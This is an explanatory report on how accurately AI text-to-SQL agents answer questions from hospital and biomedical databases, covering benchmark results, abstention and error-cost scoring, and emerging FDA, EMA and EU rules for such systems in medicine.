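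Programs that react only to unusual values can also pick up a disproportionate share of the agent's errors. For example, a hospital might set an alert for any ward with more than ten high-potassium patients. If the agent mistakenly counts tests instead of patients for some wards, their totals will be inflated and they will be more likely to trigger the alert. The alerts will then contain more errors than the agent's average confidence suggests, so the hospital should check a sample of the alerts themselves.

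If two reports quote the same wrong count, a third agent may treat them as independent confirmation. The query identifier lets that agent see that both counts came from one query.

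## How well agents do on hospital and biomedical databases

Real medical databases are larger than the three tidy tables in the potassium example, and they often store facts under names and codes that a doctor would not think to use. Published scores on these databases are mostly well below the 97% that the best agent reaches on Spider 2.0, partly because many of the tests used older models.

### What makes these data hard

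An agent first has to find the name the hospital's database uses for what the user is asking about. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about Lopressor, a brand name, when the database lists the drug as metoprolol tartrate. Databases also differ in how they lay out the same kind of information. The intensive-care database eICU stores a prescription as one string, "clopidogrel bisulfate 75 mg po tabs", while MIMIC-IV, from a Boston hospital, has separate columns for the drug, the dose and the unit.

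Agents can also miss data by searching for the wrong code. In an example from *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025), an agent had to find when a patient's respiratory rate first fell below 23 that day. It searched using the rate's code in LOINC, an international coding system for measurements, but the hospital had used its own code. The search returned nothing, so the agent reported that there was no such measurement, although there was one at 2 a.m.

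Repeated measurements and time windows make even a correctly named column hard to use. A patient may have dozens of readings in a day, and the question may be about the first, the last or the average. *ART* (2026) tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both scored 100% on 200 simple lookups, but on 200 tasks that required summarising a 24-hour window, GPT-4o mini scored 28% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%.

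When an agent finds no record of a test, the test may never have taken place, or the agent may have looked in the wrong table. Existing records can also mislead. Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatientFlowSynth* that a request for a medicine does not show that the patient received it, and that a result marked "entered in error" is not a negative result.

### EHRSQL and the 2024 competition

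Song and colleagues tested Sentinel on EHRSQL, a benchmark based on a poll of more than 200 doctors, nurses and administrators at a South Korean university hospital. Respondents listed what they would ask a voice assistant that could search patient records. Researchers turned these questions into templates and wrote queries for the MIMIC-III and eICU databases. They kept the questions that could not be answered from these databases to test abstention.

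For the 2024 competition, Lee, Kweon and colleagues moved the questions to a public sample of MIMIC-IV with 100 patients and added harder unanswerable questions. Eight teams finished, and the number of errors each made can be calculated from its reliability scores, RS(c).

The winner scored 88.17% with no penalty for errors, which means it correctly answered or justifiably refused 1,029 of the 1,167 questions. With a penalty of c = 10 per error, its score was 6.85 percentage points lower, which corresponds to eight errors. It declined the other 130 questions, although they were answerable. At the harshest setting, c = 1,167, each error subtracts 100 percentage points, so the eight errors lower the winner's score to −711.83%. A system that refused every question would have won at that setting with a score of 20%.

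The system answered a little over 800 questions and got about 1% of them wrong, so the result is much better than −711.83% makes it look.

| Team | Main way of abstaining | Handled rightly | Declined needlessly | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. LG AI Research and KAIST | Self-training on unanswerable questions | 1,029 | 130 | 8 |
| 2. PromptMind | Three models must agree | 964 | 194 | 9 |
| 3. ProbGate | Token probability threshold | 956 | 202 | 9 |
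| 4. KU-DMIS | Repeated samples must agree | 841 | 311 | 15 |
| 8. Project PRIMUS | Model may return "null" | 165 | 153 | 849 |

The winner used self-training to teach ChatGPT which questions to decline. In this method, a model labels new questions itself and then learns from those labels.

Scores in the second team's paper, *PromptMind Team at EHRSQL-2024* (Gundabathula and Kolar, 2024), imply that GPT-4 alone made 56 errors, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 made 76 and Claude 3 Opus made 82. Answering only when all three agreed left nine errors. This was 47 fewer than GPT-4 alone, but it also lost 69 questions that GPT-4 had handled correctly, so requiring agreement is the better choice only when c is above about 1.5. When only two models had to agree, GPT-4 and Opus still made 22 errors, while the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 paired with either of them made only 14 or 15, because its mistakes were different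 from theirs.

Some of this success probably depended on the fixed test. ProbGate set its threshold using the share of unanswerable questions in the practice data, which was 20%, as in the test. A hospital would not know its share in advance. KU-DMIS generated extra training questions to match the test set. Lee, Kweon and colleagues warn that training on self-made labels at test time may not be possible in live use, where a system must answer each question as it arrives. The teams also had 4,674 answerable training questions with correct queries, covering 100 of the 134 answerable templates in the test.

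Song and colleagues note that EHRSQL's official measure counts an answer of 90 as wrong if the reference query returns 90.0, so a few of the counted errors may have been harmless.

### Research databases and unwritten rules

*BiomedSQL* (Koretsky, Willey and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models apply conventions that scientists use but that are not in any schema. An expert wrote queries for 40 questions, and software swapped in other genes, diseases and drugs to make 68,000 questions. The ten tables cover genetic studies of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, drug targets and drug approvals.

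One question is whether any mutations in the gene C9orf72 increase the risk of Parkinson's disease. The query needs two conditions that the question leaves out:

```sql
AND p < 5e-08 AND b > 0
```

The first filter applies the usual significance threshold for studies that test millions of genetic variants at once. The second keeps only variants that raise the risk of the disease. Without these filters the query still runs, but it may return variants that have no proven link to the disease. Drug approvals can cause a similar error, because a drug marked "approved" may be approved for a different disease from the one in the question.

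Two expert analysts reached 90% execution accuracy on a sample of the questions. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the general models, reached 53.5% with a basic prompt. Adding sample rows, worked examples and the significance thresholds raised this to 59.0%, so these additions closed only a small part of the gap with the experts. A purpose-built agent, BMSQL, reached 62.6%. Letting it review its work up to twice more removed the last syntax errors but left accuracy at about 62%, as one would expect if most of its remaining errors were queries that ran but returned wrong results.

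The agents' written answers were right more often than their queries, because execution accuracy required exactly the same rows as the reference. Koretsky and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the written answers and record abstentions, from which the error rates follow:

| | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, single query | 73% | 8% | 19% |
| o3-mini, step-by-step agent | 74% | 3% | 23% |
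| o3-mini, BMSQL | 83% | 6% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, BMSQL | 80% | 13% | 7% |

The ordinary step-by-step agent declined to answer less often and gave more wrong answers than the single query. BMSQL with GPT-4o gave fewer right answers than the other BMSQL version but, if every question was answerable, would score higher on RS(c) for c above about 1. All of these models are from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better.

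*Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 633 expert-annotated tasks over MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Many of the tasks involve finding groups of similar patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5% on the easy tasks and 67.2% on the hard ones.

### Questions that unfold in conversation

The 2024 competition treated every question as complete, but doctors often refine a question as they go. *From Conversation to Query Execution* introduced EHR-ChatQA, a benchmark in which a language model plays the user. In some tasks the user adds conditions one at a time, and in others it changes the goal after seeing what the database holds. The best model tested, o4-mini from 2025, attempted each task five times.

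| | Average success | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| User adds conditions | 81.3% | 96.5% | 57.7% |
| User changes the goal | 35.8% | 66.2% | 7.5% |

The team had switched off the agent's randomness, so the attempts differed because the simulated user worded things differently. In one example, the user asked for patients with diabetes and then asked, "And what about their age, specifically over 65?" The agent dropped the diabetes condition and searched all patients. Other errors did not depend on the wording. About half of the failures that occurred on all five attempts came from missing a relevant term. One such term was Coumadin, a brand name for warfarin, and a count that leaves it out is another silent error.

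Real doctors also ask vague questions. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) had 14 physicians query the MIMIC-IV sample through GPT-5.4. Across this study and two pilots, the agent asked for clarification after 24.8% of the questions participants wrote themselves, but after only 1.8% of the prepared ones. Of the 42 exchanges that followed, 36% concerned which patients to include, 24% how to define a measure, and 19% the unit to count or group by, which was also the error in the potassium query.

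Nearly all of these exchanges were resolved, usually in one round, and 10 of the 14 physicians trusted the results more than those of a version that could not ask. The study measured their opinions but not whether the answers were right. The 24.8% is only the rate at which the agent chose to ask, and it may have missed some ambiguities. Some participants also complained that it asked too much.

A separate checker could look for such problems after the agent has written a query. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) tests this with 4,200 cases, split equally among correct queries, incorrect queries, ambiguous questions and unanswerable questions. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

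| | One combined check | Separate question check first | Combined check with the first check's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right queries preserved | 97.9% | 80.4% | 95.9% |
| Wrong queries corrected | 49.6% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Unanswerable questions caught | 70.7% | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| Ambiguous questions caught | 31.6% | 36.4% | 39.0% |

The third design also retries when its own verifier finds a fault. It is the best compromise, but it leaves almost half of the wrong queries uncorrected and fails to flag most ambiguous questions. For example, if a user asks only "Sodium?", a model might approve a query that returns the word "Sodium" from a list of test names.

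### Records in a shared format

Hospitals increasingly exchange patient data in a format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). It divides a patient's chart into small linked records, such as visits, prescriptions and observations, which an agent fetches with search tools instead of SQL. FHIR-AgentBench has 2,931 questions, each about a single patient's chart in this format. An average chart contains about 9,000 records, far too many for the tested agents to read in full.

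The best agent, which used o4-mini and could write code, answered 50% of the questions correctly. When it was asked how many times a patient had had ostomy output recorded, it searched the procedures, found none and answered 0. The hospital stores these records as observations, and there were 68. Such errors are hard to spot because the correct answer to about 24% of the questions is empty.

Scores have since improved, mostly through training on the benchmark. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) reports scores of 51.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and 58.7% for GLM-5. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 19.7% to 76.7% after training for this task. A hospital with good example questions might be able to do the same, but the gain may not carry over to records organised differently.

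Agents also have to handle tool failures. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) took 100 of the questions and introduced five kinds of fault in reading the records. GPT-OSS then answered 27% correctly, or 35% with added instructions. With a protective layer called MedGuard, it answered 37% correctly, but the advantage over the added instructions could be due to chance.

PatientFlowSynth shows that an agent can be right to refuse a question, but only by accident. It uses invented patients and asks, for example, whether a patient received a vaccine at their last completed visit. The chart may support the claim, refute it, contain conflicting records or have too little evidence. In FHIR, the status of a completed visit is "finished", so an agent that searches for "completed" finds nothing and may refuse because of that mistake, even when the chart does have too little evidence.

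Cuturrufo and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, on 3,600 tasks with and without a note explaining this. The note raised the share of fully correct results from 40.7% to 51.3%. A fully correct result had the right verdict, exactly the right supporting records and, where the task required one, a complete search. But when the evidence was insufficient, the model recognised this less often with the note (29.3% of cases) than without it (49.2%). The same happened in a repeat with new patients and a second model.

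The likely reason is that without the note, many searches failed and the model concluded that there was too little evidence, which was sometimes right by luck. Once it could find the visit, it often misinterpreted the records. RS(c) would give the lucky refusals full points, so a test of abstention should also check whether the agent searched in the right place.

### Use on live records

Hospitals have published very little about how such agents perform on their own data. *FastOMOP* (Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest account, reporting a trial at Lancashire Teaching Hospitals in England. The agents queried the records of more than 2 million patients, which were refreshed daily and arranged in OMOP, a common layout for research. By default, the system runs on an open model that a hospital can host itself.

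On 266 questions about the Lancashire data, the system scored 0.865 with no penalty for errors, close to its 0.84 on MIMIC-IV. This suggests results on public data can carry over, at least when both databases share a layout. But the system did much better on some types of question than others. It scored 0.94 on questions about a single condition and only 0.50 on questions about a single drug. Accuracy fell to 0.4 when a question combined three or more medical concepts.

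The system may have declined to answer some of the questions it missed. If it instead gave wrong answers to all of them, its score at c = 10 would be about −0.49.

Fixed software checks every query before it runs and allows only reading from approved tables. It blocked all 20 attempts to misuse the system. This protects the data, but a query that wrongly counts tests instead of patients would still pass. The system also declined all 20 questions that had nothing to do with the database. Those are easy cases, and with only 20, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

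The trial's questions came from templates, filled in so that the answer was never empty. Staff did not ask them in the course of their work. The same is true of Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's test at Bayer, in which about 4% of answers were wrong. The EHR-ChatQA team reviewed the logs of a text-to-SQL system at a large medical centre and found that vague questions and mismatched terms were the main obstacles, but they give no error rate. How often staff receive a wrong answer in everyday use is therefore unknown.

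### What intensive-care data leave untested

Most of these benchmarks draw on MIMIC or eICU, which hold the records of intensive-care patients in US hospitals. Staff measure these patients constantly, whereas in an outpatient clinic months may pass between two potassium tests, and a patient may have had another one elsewhere in between. An agent that does well on intensive-care data has rarely had to handle such gaps.

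Several tests use the public samples, whose small size makes a faulty query more likely to match the reference by chance. FHIR-AgentBench leaves out questions about groups of patients because fetching that many records takes too long, so it would not include the potassium question.

The databases are also simpler than those in daily use. SCARE's versions have five to ten tables, and the organisers of the 2024 competition removed values that appeared in more than one table, to reduce ambiguity. Models may also have memorised the layouts. EHR-ChatQA found that leading models could write queries for MIMIC-IV and eICU without looking at the schema, and therefore renamed every table and column. Scores from tests that kept the original names may overstate how well an agent would handle an unfamiliar hospital's database.

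Finally, the data in these benchmarks never change. In a working hospital, laboratories correct earlier results, wards adopt new codes, and staff may not enter a morning potassium reading until the afternoon. A query that is right at noon can therefore be wrong by six, and a benchmark with one fixed answer per question cannot measure how an agent handles such changes.

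## What medical and pharmaceutical rules require

Whether an agent's accuracy on a hospital database is good enough depends on what people do with its answers. A drug company that overestimates how many patients could join a trial wastes some planning time, but a patient may die if a doctor acts on a wrong potassium value. Regulators have begun to write rules for some of these uses, but they mostly let the companies and hospitals involved decide what error rate is acceptable.

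### What an error costs in four uses

The penalty c is the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. The table uses invented figures for this harm, measured in staff time, for four uses of the same agent. Chow's rule gives the confidence the agent needs before it should answer. The last column shows how many answers would have to be checked, and all found right, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is low enough.

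| Use | A right answer saves | A wrong answer costs, on average | c | Confidence needed | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early estimate of how many patients could join a trial | 2 hours | 6 hours | 3 | 75% | 11 |
| Whether a patient qualifies for a trial, if a nurse checks afterwards | 20 minutes | 3 hours | 9 | 90% | 29 |
| Whether a patient qualifies for a trial, if nobody checks | 20 minutes | 33 hours | 99 | 99% | 299 |
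| A patient's latest potassium value, at the bedside | 1 minute | 5 hours | 300 | 99.7% | 901 |

The bedside penalty is based on the assumptions that one wrong value in 200 leads to serious harm and that the hospital would use 1,000 staff hours to prevent one such case, which comes to five hours per wrong value. The penalty is high partly because a correct value brings little benefit when the doctor can find it in the laboratory system in about a minute.

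Even 901 checked answers would not be enough if the checkers made mistakes on more than about 1 in 300 answers. The experts in Chongqing disagreed more often than that.

A nurse's check lowers the penalty for trial selection from 99 to 9, because the nurse catches most of the patients who should not be on the list. But the nurse can't catch patients the agent wrongly left out, because nobody looks at their charts.

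Whoever sets c should be accountable for the harm. For the early estimate, that could be the manager whose team would have to redo the plan. In a trial, the patients bear the risk, so the sponsor (the company responsible for the trial) should agree on c with the doctors who run the trial and the ethics committee that reviews it. At the bedside, the hospital's clinical and laboratory leads should set c.

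### The FDA's draft framework

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, which proposes a way to assess such uses. It covers AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, as well as internal planning that doesn't affect patients or study results. The proposal therefore probably wouldn't cover the early estimate, but it would cover selecting patients for a trial.

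Suppose a sponsor is testing a heart drug that can raise potassium and wants an agent to find suitable patients in hospital records. The seven steps might go as follows.

1. **Define the question.** Which patients have had no potassium above 6.0 in samples taken in the past six months?
2. **Define the context of use**, meaning the model's role and the other evidence that goes with it. The agent proposes candidates, and a nurse reads each chart and repeats the blood test before the first dose.
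3. **Assess the model risk.**
4. **Plan how to show that the model is credible for this use.** The sponsor chooses test questions, measures of performance and pass marks, ideally after talking to the FDA.
5. **Carry out the plan.**
6. **Report the results**, including any departures from the plan.
7. **Decide whether the model is adequate.**

Model risk in step 3 combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the decision rests on the AI compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be.

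The FDA illustrates this with two invented cases. In the first, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying for 24 hours of observation. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, a camera system checks whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, but staff also measure a sample from every batch. The consequence is high and the influence is low, so the risk is medium.

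The agent in the heart drug trial would be high-risk if it alone decided who received the drug. If the laboratory had stored a very high reading as a null, the query would miss it, and the agent could propose someone whom the drug might kill. The nurse's blood test would catch this, which reduces the agent's influence and probably lowers the risk to medium, as with the vials. The consequence rating stays high because the FDA assesses it without considering how the sponsor uses the model. The penalty c combines influence and consequence, so the nurse's check changes it a lot.

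The repeat test doesn't help with patients the agent missed, for example because their records use an unfamiliar name for a diagnosis. Leaving them out doesn't endanger them, but it could make the trial's participants less representative.

Step 4 is better suited to a small model that the sponsor trained than to a commercial language model. The suggested plan describes the model's settings and its training data, including any data that somebody else used to train it. A sponsor that rents a closed model can't supply most of this. But the FDA adjusts its requests to the risk, and might ask for very little about a low-risk model.

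The recommendations on testing are easier to follow. The test data should be independent of the development data, for instance because they come from another hospital. The sponsor should describe how it established the right answers and how well that method works. Most text-to-SQL benchmarks would do badly on this. The sponsor should also explain how it estimated the model's confidence, and repeated runs may help measure uncertainty. If a person works with the model, the test should cover the two together.

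Every performance figure should also come with a confidence interval. An agent that gets 95 of 100 test questions right has a true accuracy of roughly 89% to 98%, so a test of that size couldn't show whether it meets a 90% requirement.

If the evidence falls short at step 7, the sponsor can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the intended use. For a data agent, changing the approach could mean replacing the queries it writes itself with fixed queries that an analyst has checked.

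The framework is apparently still a draft, since FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes it as one and also lists a document from January 2026. A final version would not be binding either. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had both left, which made it uncertain how quickly the agency's AI plans would advance. A newsletter from The FDA Group reports that the agency's drug centre also plans a draft on software assurance for AI systems in drug manufacturing and clinical research. FDA (2026) explains on its website that US federal agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so searches for these documents may need both terms.

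### Ten joint principles

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) agreed on ten principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence about medicines. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) describes each in only a sentence or two and sets no thresholds, but two of the principles are directly relevant to data agents.

Under Principle 6, companies should document the origin of the data, the processing steps and the "analytical decisions" in a traceable and verifiable way. An agent makes such a decision when it selects tests by the taken_on column instead of reported_on. The saved query shows which column it used but not why. The model's written reasoning may give a reason, but nobody can be sure that it produced the choice. A sponsor would do better to make such decisions in advance and record who made them.

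Under Principle 8, performance tests should cover the complete system, including how people interact with the AI, so an execution accuracy score alone would not be enough.

### Draft Annex 22 and the "undecided" outcome

European regulators have proposed more specific rules, but only for making medicines. Manufacturers in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), rules meant to ensure that every batch is safe and of the right quality. On 7 July 2025 the EU and PIC/S, an organisation of medicines inspectorates, jointly published a draft addition to GMP on AI.

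PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An example is a manufacturer whose staff ask a data agent whether any test result for a batch was out of range, and release the batch based on the answer. The annex would not apply to a hospital counting its patients.

The draft's section on confidence describes a simple form of abstention. During testing, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction where applicable. The model should also have a threshold, so that it makes predictions only when suitable. If confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model mark the outcome as "undecided". The draft doesn't specify the threshold or limit how often a model may be undecided. A model that left nearly every case to staff could therefore comply, so a manufacturer should also set a minimum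 share of cases that the model must decide.

A specialist in the manufacturing process is responsible for the pass marks, and the company must approve them before testing starts. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human processes, so they don't know what rate the model would have to match.

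Under the draft, manufacturers should also verify test labels by a process that ensures a very high degree of correctness, such as independent checks by several experts. BIRD Mini-Dev would not meet this standard, because auditors found errors in more than half of its questions. The draft discourages using generative AI to produce test data or labels, a practice now common in text-to-SQL research.

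However, none of this currently permits a data agent in critical work. For such work, the draft allows only models that are both static, meaning they don't learn during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. It also excludes generative AI and large language models by name, so switching off a model's randomness would not make it acceptable. Manufacturers could still use these models for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

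### The dispute over the exclusion

The consultation on the draft ended on 7 October 2025. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports from an EMA official's talk in April 2026 that many respondents opposed excluding a whole technology and preferred rules that depend on how critical the use is and what controls surround it.

EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the group drafting the annex reviewed it in private on the second. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the questions included how reliably guardrails can detect or contain made-up data, and what should happen when they fail. EMA also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

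Drapeau reports that no final text had appeared by 11 August, so the exclusion was still the published draft position. The inspectors' working group planned to send a final version to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026.

Drapeau doubts that the exclusion will survive but explains why language models fit the draft's controls poorly. A manufacturer can't prove that its test questions were absent from training data it has never seen. A model's explanation of an answer is more generated text and may not describe how the model reached that answer. The probability a model gives its words doesn't measure whether they are true. A supplier can also change a hosted model without the manufacturer noticing.

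Some of these objections are weaker for data agents. A manufacturer can write new questions about its own private records, and the answers are very unlikely to have been in the training data. It can also run an open model on its own machines and keep the model unchanged. An agent's query is better evidence than an explanation, because anyone who knows SQL can check what the query computes.

The objection about confidence is harder to answer. Recalibrated scores can rank a data agent's answers fairly well, but the studies so far have found errors in far too many high-confidence answers to rely on them when releasing a batch of medicine.

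Drapeau argues against the exclusion because drug makers have always relied on people without requiring them all to behave identically. Drug makers train people, test them on particular tasks and make a named person accountable for each decision. Drapeau proposes to treat AI similarly, by qualifying one person to use one version of one system for one task, and testing again when any of these changes.

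The comparison with people has limits, because operators tend to make different mistakes and a colleague may notice them. A model that misreads a column can make the same mistake for every batch without causing a query error. A risk-based rule could still work where an independent measurement would reveal the mistake, as with the vials, but it is much harder to justify where the agent's answer is the only evidence.

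### A warning letter about unchecked AI output

The FDA has acted against a manufacturer that relied on AI without checking it. After inspecting a maker of homeopathic products in Michigan, the agency issued a letter dated 2 April 2026 (FDA, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). The company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records.

The FDA objected that nobody had reviewed the documents for accuracy and compliance with the manufacturing rules. It did not object to the use of AI as such. Inspectors also found that the company had sold products without validating its production process. The owner replied that the AI agent "never told" the company that the law required validation. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output it uses for these purposes.

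Besides the problems with AI, inspectors saw insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a careful company whose reviewers missed an error. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) notes that earlier AI-related warning letters had instead dealt with whether an AI system was itself a medical device.

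The owner took the agent's silence to mean that nothing was missing. That case involved no database, but users of data agents could make the same mistake. A doctor who receives a count without a warning may assume that the question was clear and the data complete, although most models fail to detect most flawed questions unless the prompt includes a warning about them.

### When the EU AI Act applies

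The EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, keep it consistent throughout the system's life, and state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The system must log events automatically and allow the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They should be aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The Act doesn't specify an accuracy figure or require abstention.

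A data agent is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. Software that guides the diagnosis or treatment of individual patients usually needs this approval. An agent is also high-risk if its purpose is on the Act's list, which includes sorting patients for emergency care. An agent that produces a monthly count of high potassium results would meet neither condition, but one that decides which patients to recall urgently would probably be a medical device. An agent that looks up one stored value is a borderline case. EU guidance doesn't treat simple search software as a medical device, but an agent that also interprets the value does more than simple search.

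Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) concludes that most uses of AI in a medicine's life cycle won't count as high-risk, so these duties won't apply to them. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

The EU has postponed its high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. US rules for bedside use are also unsettled. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA is asking for views on a "competency-based" approach to medical devices that use generative AI.

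### What current agents can show

These documents differ in legal force and scope, but a hospital or drug company could prepare for all of them with much the same evidence.

| Requirement | What a data agent can already provide | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable queries | The query, its result and the steps before it | A reliable reason for each choice |
| Repeatable results | The same number when the same query runs on the same data | The same query when somebody asks the question again |
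| Recorded refusals | A log of withheld answers and their confidence | Checks on whether the refusals were justified |
| Human review | The reviewer's name and decision | Evidence that reviewers notice errors |

An auditor who reruns a saved query may get a different number because the data have changed. If the laboratory corrects a March potassium result in April, the count can change from 3 to 2 even though the agent made no mistake. The hospital has to keep a copy of the data as they were when the query first ran, or use a database that stores every earlier version. It should also record the versions of the model, the prompt and the schema, since changing any of them could change the query.

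Asking an agent the same question several times is a stricter test than asking it once. On EHR-ChatQA, even the best agent often solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others. Fixed queries largely avoid this inconsistency.

Refusals are easy to log, although they were not counted for Apple's retail system. A useful log would include the question, the reason for refusing, the agent's confidence and the threshold at the time, and what the user did next. Analysts could then answer a sample of the refused questions themselves to estimate how many the agent should have answered.

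These rules rely on human review more than any other control, and its value depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time and the reviewer never rejects a right answer. To reach the 99% accuracy needed for trial selection without a later check, the reviewer has to catch at least 81% of the errors. For bedside use, the reviewer has to catch at least 94%. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people who had sources to consult avoided only about a third of the AI's errors, although they were answering general questions outside their own field.

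Drapeau recommends testing whether reviewers can detect specific, known kinds of failure under realistic time pressure. For a data agent, a hospital could mix deliberately faulty answers, such as a count of tests labelled as a count of patients, into the reviewers' normal work and record how many they catch.
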